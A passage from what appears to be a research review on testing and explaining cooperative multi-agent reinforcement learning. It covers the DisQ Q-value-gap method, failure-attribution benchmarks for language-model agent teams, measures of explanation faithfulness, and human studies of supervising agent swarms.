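Developers would rather find failures before a system goes into use, but simulating every possible situation takes too long. Most earlier work on testing cooperative MARL disturbs the agents' observations or actions to see how far performance falls. Gross and colleagues point out that this addresses attacks, not failures that come from the agents' own learned coordination. They also describe MASTest, which looks for varied failures but has to run episodes before it can judge them.

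Their own method, DisQ (short for "disagreeing Q-values"), chooses promising tests before running them. Agents that share a reward are all forecasting the same return, so a large disagreement suggests that something is wrong. The Q-value gap adds up the differences between the agents' best Q-values:

$$\text{gap}(s) = \sum_{i<j} \Bigl|\max_a Q_i(o_i,a) - \max_a Q_j(o_j,a)\Bigr|$$

If A, B and C expect the team to save 12, 11 and 3 seconds, the gap is 1 + 9 + 8 = 18. Calculating it takes one pass through each agent's network and no simulation. DisQ uses this gap to decide what to test, and people can understand it, so the same number serves both testing and explanation.

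The threshold is the 90th percentile of the gaps at the start of 25 random episodes. DisQ runs only the starting situations with a larger gap. About 10% should pass, but the share varies because 25 episodes are a small sample. In repeated calibrations, it averaged 12.8% and was between 4.4% and 24.6% in 90% of cases.

The candidate situations can come from random sampling or from a genetic algorithm, which recombines and alters starting positions that led to low rewards. The clearest success was in Speaker Listener, a game where one agent knows the target but can't move and has to direct another agent to it. These results are for agents with separate networks:

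| Testing method | Episodes run | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25,000 | 1,250 | 5.0% |
| Random with DisQ | 4,310 | 491 | 11.4% |
| Genetic | 25,000 | 2,691 | 10.8% |
| Genetic with DisQ | 4,444 | 1,008 | 22.7% |

The researchers defined a failure as a reward in the worst 5% of random tests, so the count of 1,250 failures is not a finding. DisQ's effect shows in the failure rate, which it roughly doubled with either source of candidates. Genetic testing without DisQ still found the most failures in total, so DisQ is mainly useful when each simulation takes a lot of time or compute.

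One agent acting badly can also produce a low reward, so not all of these failures are failures of coordination. In two-agent Simple Spread with separate networks, agents collided in 47.6% of the failed episodes and in 21.7% of the others.

### Where DisQ did not help

DisQ made no practical difference in a grid game where a knight and a wizard fight zombies. The agents' starting positions accounted for only 0.4% of the variation in reward, so selecting tests by their starting situation had little chance of working. Also, no large gap appeared at any point in the episode in 85.4% of failures when the agents shared a network and 62.8% when they had separate ones.

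DisQ was sometimes worse than random testing. When three agents in Simple Spread shared a network, 3.4% of the random tests that DisQ selected were failures, compared with 5.0% without selection. In the two-agent version, with a policy a tenth of the way through its training, 2.7% of the selected tests were failures. Q-values are often poor forecasts early in training, so disagreements between them mean little.

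DisQ can also check the gap too early to catch a failure. In two-agent Simple Spread with separate networks, 22.3% of failures had a large gap at the start and 59.5% developed one only later. Monitoring the gap throughout an episode would catch both groups, but it would also raise an alarm in 37.6% of the episodes that didn't fail.

DisQ can't be used with many MARL systems because it needs a separate Q-value estimate from each agent. For example, agents trained with MAPPO usually share one critic, which estimates the value of a situation but not of each action.

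### When agents may rightly disagree

A Q-value is a forecast based on what one agent can observe, so agents with different views can disagree without either being wrong. If a van hides C from B but not from A, A may expect the team to save 4 seconds while B expects 9. B's forecast could be correct on average across all the occasions when the road looks that way to B, and A's could be correct for those when C is there.

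When all the agents run the same network, a gap can only come from differences in their observations. This may be why monitoring throughout the episode was uninformative for these teams. In two-agent Simple Spread, the gap exceeded the threshold at some point in 26.2% of failures and 25.2% of other episodes. With separate networks, the figures were 81.8% and 37.6%.

A justified disagreement can still be a useful warning. In Speaker Listener, the two agents always have different information, yet genetic testing with DisQ produced failures 18.2% of the time even when they shared a network. Perhaps coordination is hardest when the agents' information differs most. To find out why A and B disagree at the junction, an engineer could remove the van in the simulator and recalculate the disagreement. If it disappears, the blocked view caused it; otherwise, the two networks probably value the same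 scene differently.

Agents may also be right to disagree when part of their reward is individual. Gross and colleagues found that DisQ helped less as the individual share of the reward grew, and hardly at all once that share exceeded 90%.

Agents can agree and still be unsafe. In the three-car standstill, each car sees the same thing, a car on its right. If all three run the same network, their Q-values are identical, so the gap is zero and DisQ would skip the test.

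A gap also doesn't explain much of a failure by itself. In one example, two agents each predicted a total reward of about −40, and their predictions differed by 4.5, just above the threshold of 3.79. The team received −83, so both predictions were wrong by roughly ten times the gap between them. Discounting may account for some of this error, since it affects Q-values but not the episode's total.

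### Teams of language models

Errors also spread through teams of language-model agents. For example, one agent might misread a number, another might copy it into a table, and a third might use the table to give a wrong answer. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the task of using the record of a failed run to identify the agent responsible and the step at which it made the decisive error. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 126 runs by automatically assembled teams, averaging 8.7 steps, and 58 runs by a hand-designed team, averaging 51.6 steps.

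The decisive step in a failure is the earliest one whose correction would have led to success. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which introduced the TraceElephant benchmark, instead defines it as the earliest step after which failure is inevitable. Suppose an agent misreads a figure at step 3, and at step 8 a checker misses the last chance to catch the error. The agent that misread the figure is at fault under the first definition, and the checker under the second.

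The more successful methods trace links between steps rather than simply asking a model to read the whole record. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) works backwards from the final answer, following handoffs between agents and distinctive numbers or names that recur. The diagnosing model sees only the linked steps in detail, and it was less accurate when every step was included. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces where an error enters the record and whether later steps pass it on or correct it. Without this tracing, accuracy in finding that step fell from 32.8% to 1.7% on the hand-designed team's runs.

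*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to find the decisive step from a language model's internal activity as it processes the record. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failures from longer runs. The decisive step came a median of 48 steps before the end. The table gives the best recent results for finding the exact step.

| Benchmark | Exact step found | Reported by |
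|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 46.7% | Luo and colleagues |
| TraceElephant, two of its three systems | 35.7% and 27.0% | Jin and colleagues |
| LongRCA Bench | 24.1% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Who&When Pro (planted errors) | 91.4% | Jin and colleagues |

Finding the responsible agent is easier. On Who&When, Luo and colleagues identified the right one in 69.6% of runs using Claude Sonnet 5.5. Liao and colleagues' results work out to about 69% with GPT-4o, a much older model. This is arguably the stronger result, because they didn't tell the model the correct answer to the team's task. On LongRCA Bench, which has longer runs, the best accuracy in identifying the responsible agent was 54.2%, from an earlier method that Luo and colleagues tested for comparison.

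### Planted errors and natural ones

The 91.4% for Who&When Pro stands out because its errors are planted. Each failure was made by replaying the beginning of a run and then inserting one error, so its starting point is known exactly. But a planted error may have telltale wording. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranks steps using little more than the words and letter sequences they contain. It found 90.9% of the planted errors in Who&When Pro but only 27.1% of the natural ones in TraceElephant.

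*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found a similar contrast. A simple word-based classifier was more accurate than GPT-4.1 on planted errors (65.7% versus 48.1%) but less accurate on natural ones (20.0% versus 54.5%). The type of task may explain part of this contrast, because all the coding failures were planted. Among the 68 failures in agentic tasks, the classifier's accuracy was only 12.5 percentage points higher on planted errors than on natural ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

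The failures in Shefin and colleagues' experiments were also planted. Their method might be much less accurate when a failure arises from the learned policies themselves, so we can't assume that its accuracy of 88.2% to 99.4% would hold for real accidents.

Many natural failures have no clear decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied single agents that handle customer requests. They replayed the runs and confirmed a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures. In most of the others, the agent gave up, and by convention the label went to the step where it did so. A rule that always named the last step therefore matched the label 67% to 96% of the time, without using anything else from the run. They recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule of this kind.

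Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that researchers should confirm a cause by running a counterfactual replay that changes only the suspected cause, rather than relying on a plausible reading of the record. The "counterfactual verification" in Liao and colleagues' method asks a language model whether correcting the suspected step would have prevented the failure, without running such a replay.

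Even a replay that gives the same result every time can differ from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a program whose tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state several times. The restored copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed the differences. The same check would suit a MARL simulator, where an investigator could replay the episode unchanged and confirm that it matches the recording before changing any agent's action.

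Nothing indicates that these language-model teams learned to cooperate through reinforcement learning. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) reports that the runs in Who&When come from two systems, CaptainAgent and Magentic-One, with GPT-4o choosing the actions. The model that learned from rewards was AgenTracer, which diagnoses failures. It trained on 2,500 labelled failures and found the exact step where the failure started in 37.3% of the automatically assembled teams' runs and 20.7% of the hand-designed team's.

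The results on Who&When may not carry over to MARL. In Who&When, only one agent acts at each step, so finding the step also identifies the agent. At the junction, agents A, B and C all act at every time step, and the log contains positions, speeds and actions instead of written messages.

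## How can one tell whether an explanation is true and useful?

A good explanation accurately describes what produced the behaviour, which researchers call faithfulness. It also helps a person do something better, such as predict what the agents will do or repair a fault. These properties need separate tests because an explanation can have one without the other. For example, a printout of every weight in car A's network is completely faithful, but it doesn't help a person predict what the car will do or repair a fault.

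A faithful explanation can also describe a bad decision. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) showed people videos of drone missions. In one, a drone misidentified an object on the ground as a person and began to track it. The interface always displayed the drone's assessment, which in this case was wrong. A supervisor needs to see that assessment to compare it with the scene and spot the mistake.

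### Agreement with the policy

The simplest test of a surrogate model is to measure how often it chooses the same action as the policy it imitates. This percentage means little without a baseline. If car B waits 90% of the time, a surrogate that always waits agrees with it 90% of the time without explaining any of the car's decisions.

Small disagreements between surrogates and networks also add up across a team. If each car's surrogate matches its network 95% of the time, and the mismatches are independent, all three match on only 86% of time steps. For the 34 westbound gantries on Interstate 24, the figure would be 17%. The surrogates therefore need to control the agents together, as in the decision-tree and Overcooked experiments, before anyone relies on them to explain the team.

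### Changing what the explanation names

A stronger test is to intervene on what the explanation presents as important. The usual version, as in Maliha and Hougen's test of MAGIC-MASK, removes those elements and measures how far performance falls. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes removing everything else, which should make little difference to performance if the explanation is right.

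These tests can give opposite verdicts. Suppose A waits whenever it sees another car at the junction. It sees B and C, and C is waiting for B. An engineer could test the explanation "A is waiting because of B" in three ways:

- Show A's network only B. A still waits, so the explanation passes.
- Delete B from A's input but leave C. A still waits, so the explanation fails.
- Remove B from the simulated road. C crosses, and then A crosses too, so the explanation passes.

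B is enough to make A wait, but A's network doesn't need B in order to choose "wait" at this moment. B is still what holds up the junction, because it keeps C there. The first two tests correspond to standard measures called sufficiency and comprehensiveness:

$$\text{sufficiency} = P(\text{wait} \mid \text{B and C}) - P(\text{wait} \mid \text{B only})$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = P(\text{wait} \mid \text{B and C}) - P(\text{wait} \mid \text{C only})$$

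A good explanation has a low sufficiency score and a high comprehensiveness score. If A has a 95% probability of waiting in every case, both scores are zero, so the explanation does well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness.

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show that these two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Each can also disagree with a third measure, infidelity, which checks how well an explanation's numerical scores predict changes in the output. They argue that evaluators must justify three choices: which altered inputs to compare, which responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results.

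The case study is about letters refusing credit, but the same choices matter at the junction. An engineer who is debugging A's network should change A's input, while one who wants to clear the junction should remove B from the road. Averaging the results is risky for safety, because an explanation that holds in 99 situations and fails in the one that leads to a crash would still get a nearly perfect score.

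As with SHAP, removing things can also produce unrealistic inputs, and the network's output may change for that reason alone.

### Planting a known answer

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by deliberately changing one agent and checking whether the explanation identifies the change. They can break the agent, replace it with a weaker one or give it an unusual goal. Success shows that the method can find that kind of change, but faults that arise naturally may be harder to find, as the work on language-model teams suggests.

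A failure can also have several sources. *Aegis* (2025), a benchmark for teams of language models, labels each failure with every faulty agent and its types of error. *AgentSoV* (2026) reports how well different methods do on it:

| Method | Top suspect is faulty | Complete set of faulty agents found |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 44.9% | 9.0% |
| GPT-5.5, reading the whole record | 84.2% | 16.5% |
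| AgentSoV | 89.7% | 46.8% |

GPT-5.5 looks almost as good as AgentSoV if the test requires finding only one faulty agent, but it found every faulty agent in only one of every six failures. An engineer who repaired only the agent it ranked first could leave other faults in place.

Giving agents an unusual strategy can reveal explanations that rely on guesswork. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) simulated a rescue team with an engineer who clears rubble and a medic who treats victims. The agents followed hand-written strategies, so the researchers knew the correct explanations. Under "Rescue", the agents deal with rubble and victims as they find them, while under "Search" they explore all the rooms first.

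Sometimes both strategies lead to the same next move, such as the engineer going east. In 20 such cases where the agents were following "Search", GPT-4 never identified the strategy from the situation and the task description alone. Examples of the agents' past behaviour didn't help. GPT-4 assumed that a rescue team would be rescuing people. When it also received the relevant rules from a decision tree that imitated the agent, it identified the strategy in 18 of the 20 cases.

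The wrong explanations fitted the move the agent had just made, so they would have passed a test based on that move alone. GPT-4 did much better on similar cases where the agents were following "Rescue", because its assumption happened to be true. Tests therefore need to include some agents that don't do what people expect.

### Repeating and comparing explanations

Many explanation methods use random sampling, so another check is whether repeated runs give similar explanations. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) measures this stability by generating ten explanations of the same decision and averaging the correlation between them. Low stability is a good reason to doubt an explanation, but high stability is little evidence that it is correct, because a method that always identifies B as the cause would be perfectly stable.

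Retraining the agents with a new random seed can produce a team that behaves differently. If B goes first in one trained team and C goes first in another, faithful explanations of the two teams should differ. Finding the same explanation across many seeds supports a general claim about the training method, but it doesn't confirm what happened in any one team.

Agreement between methods is also limited evidence, because two methods can share the same mistake. Unrealistic inputs can mislead both LIME and SHAP, for example. Agreement between SHAP and a replay in the simulator would be more convincing. Two methods can also disagree without either being wrong. Leave-one-out and Shapley scores differ at the junction because they measure different things.

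### Is there a benchmark for MARL?

MARL still appears to lack a shared benchmark with known correct explanations. *From Individual Decisions to Team Emergence* lists evaluation standards among the field's main challenges. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* notes that recent evaluation frameworks mainly suit explanations that score input features in static tasks, where a model makes one prediction at a time.

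Researchers test explanations on SMAC, but it provides only the battles, with no measure of explanation quality. *Translate Policy to Language* (2025) counts an explanation as effective if GPT-4o can infer the agent's decision from it. An explanation could pass this test while giving the wrong reason for the decision. For example, if a unit attacks enemy 3 because that enemy is closest, the explanation "enemy 3 is the weakest" would still lead GPT-4o to the right action.

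For single agents, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, introduced a better test called CRAFTER-XAI-Bench. It uses three agents trained with different rewards in a survival game. One looks for diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with a question such as why the agent is making a pickaxe instead of a sword. It checks an explanation like this:

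1. A language model derives five predictions from the explanation, each about what the agent would do if a particular part of the situation were different.
2. A program makes each change and runs the real policy.
3. The score is the share of predictions that match the policy's actual choice.

Explanations from an ordinary language model scored 0.99 for fluency but only 0.14 for faithfulness. Asking the model to reflect on its draft raised faithfulness only to 0.18. Kim and colleagues' method, which tests the claims in a draft on the policy before answering, reached 0.46. This is a clear improvement, but the method has an advantage on the benchmark because both check claims by editing the situation. The scores also aren't the percentage of true statements, because each explanation gets its own set of predictions and some are easier than others.

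A version for teams would have to run every agent's policy for several steps after each change. Checking only A's next action could confirm that A is waiting for B, but not that three cars are waiting for each other in a loop. The benchmark could include teams with hand-written coordination rules, so that the correct explanation of the group's behaviour is also known.

### Preference and prediction

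Researchers usually measure an explanation's usefulness by whether it helps people predict what the agents will do. Many studies also ask people how much they like, understand or trust an explanation, but the explanations people rate highest may not be the ones that best help them predict.

In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) gave 231 people explanations of a simulated self-driving car on a motorway. Each person saw the car's policy as a decision tree, as one of two kinds of text or as a short program. The content came from the same tree, so only the format differed. People rated text as more usable but predicted the car's behaviour better with the tree.

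In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025), 100 people tried to identify the goal of an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man. There were four possible goals, including losing a life as quickly as possible, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
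| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of future rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Participants felt they understood the descriptions of the next action almost as well as the videos, but they answered correctly about half as often with the descriptions. Their "very confident" answers based on these descriptions were right only 20.8% of the time. The reward forecasts did better than chance mainly because losing a life was the only goal with negative rewards. Some participants found the survey confusing, which may have lowered the scores.

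These two studies involved one agent at a time. In Zhang and colleagues' study of the rescue team, 29 people predicted an agent's next move before and after reading an explanation. With explanations based on decision-tree rules, the odds of a correct prediction were about four times the odds with no explanation, and 14 times the odds with explanations based on past behaviour. This suggests that explanations based on past behaviour were worse than none, although the researchers didn't report that comparison.

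Even so, people showed no significant preference between the two kinds of explanation. In interviews, some said that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy, but they still liked it as much or more because it could have been true of another agent.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that people can't reliably spot false statements in explanations, but their data are too imprecise to establish this. Their figures imply a 95% confidence interval in which the odds of people marking an explanation as false when it contained an error were between about a quarter and ten times the odds when it didn't.

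Ratings and performance can also improve together, as they did for the answers to users' questions in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*. The summaries in the same paper significantly improved only one of the seven ratings, completeness, even though participants learned their scores before rating the summaries. Ratings are therefore useful for finding out which explanations people will accept, but they can't replace tests of how well people perform.

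### Supervising a team

Supervisors have to decide whether a plan is sound and fix it if it isn't, which takes more than predicting the next action. In *CE-MRS*, Schneider, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested this with 22 people and a simulated team of four emergency vehicles. The vehicles used a planning program instead of learned policies, but the supervisor's job was similar to checking a MARL team.

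Each participant reviewed six plans with seven tasks each. In four of them, the researchers had planted five errors in the information used to make the plan, such as a wrong speed for a vehicle. Participants could propose a different assignment of vehicles to tasks and read an explanation of how it compared with the original. Half received explanations that included the vehicles' abilities and the tasks' requirements, while the other half received an older kind that mainly compared completion times.

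People given the fuller explanations fixed 62.7% of the errors, compared with 29.5% for those given the older kind. They also made fewer unnecessary changes, averaging 1.3 instead of 5.2. But they were no better at judging whether their final plan was correct, and were right in 18.2% of cases compared with 22.7% in the other group. At least one error remained in 75% of the plans repaired with the fuller explanations, so a supervisor could have approved a plan that was improved but still unsafe.

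Researchers know less about which explanations would help someone who supervises a large swarm. *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)* (2023) surveyed 26 swarm experts because researchers had not established which questions explanations of a swarm should answer, or whether explanations designed for other AI systems would help.

### Trust without better judgement

An explanation can do harm if it makes people accept advice they should reject. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which people who saw explanations sometimes deferred to the AI instead of checking its suggestions. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) notes that explanations do not necessarily improve how well people and AI perform together. These findings come mostly from decisions with a single AI adviser.

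The same danger exists with swarms. In *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions*, 32 people supervised simulated drones that recommended whether to collect possible targets. When the recommendations were more reliable, people accepted more of the good ones but rejected fewer of the bad ones. Trust accounted for part of the effect. The experiment varied reliability, not explanations, but an explanation that raises trust could have a similar effect.

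A single accuracy figure can hide an increase in the number of bad recommendations that operators accept. Suppose a swarm makes 90 good recommendations and 10 bad ones. Without explanations, an operator accepts 80 of the good ones and rejects 8 of the bad ones, making 88 correct decisions. With explanations, the operator accepts 88 of the good ones and rejects 4 of the bad ones, making 92. Accuracy has improved, but the operator now accepts 6 bad recommendations instead of 2. Safety studies should therefore report wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected recommendations separately.

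The effect of an explanation also depends on its type. In an online experiment with 180 people, Daronnat et al. (2022), in *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness*, found that one level of explanation improved performance while another raised trust. Explanations that informed people's decisions also worked better than those that steered them towards a particular choice. Together with the gains in prediction and repair, these results are evidence that explanations do more than make people more trusting, but they don't show that trust rises only when it is warranted.

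### Operators and time pressure

Most of these participants were students or people recruited online, and few had supervised a fleet. The drone study with the mistaken belief did include experienced operators, but they watched recorded missions of about 90 seconds. Schneider and colleagues' sessions lasted between an hour and an hour and a half, and participants considered one plan at a time. A control room operator may have several alarms at once and much less time for each.

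Some explanations would also arrive too late. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) compared four methods for finding a similar situation in which an agent would have acted differently. The agent moved bicycles between five simulated docking stations. Three of the methods took an average of 35 to 191 seconds per explanation, while a gantry on Interstate 24 sets a new speed limit every 30 seconds. The fourth took less than a millisecond after many hours of preparation, but 18% of the situations it produced were impossible, such as a station with more bicycles than it can hold.

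A more realistic experiment would give trained operators a simulated fleet, several tasks and a time limit. Most episodes would run normally, and a few would contain faults whose source the researchers knew. Some operators would get no explanations, some would get faithful ones, and some would get false ones that were just as fluent. If the false explanations raised performance as much as the faithful ones, the benefit would have come from something other than their content, such as prompting operators to look more carefully.
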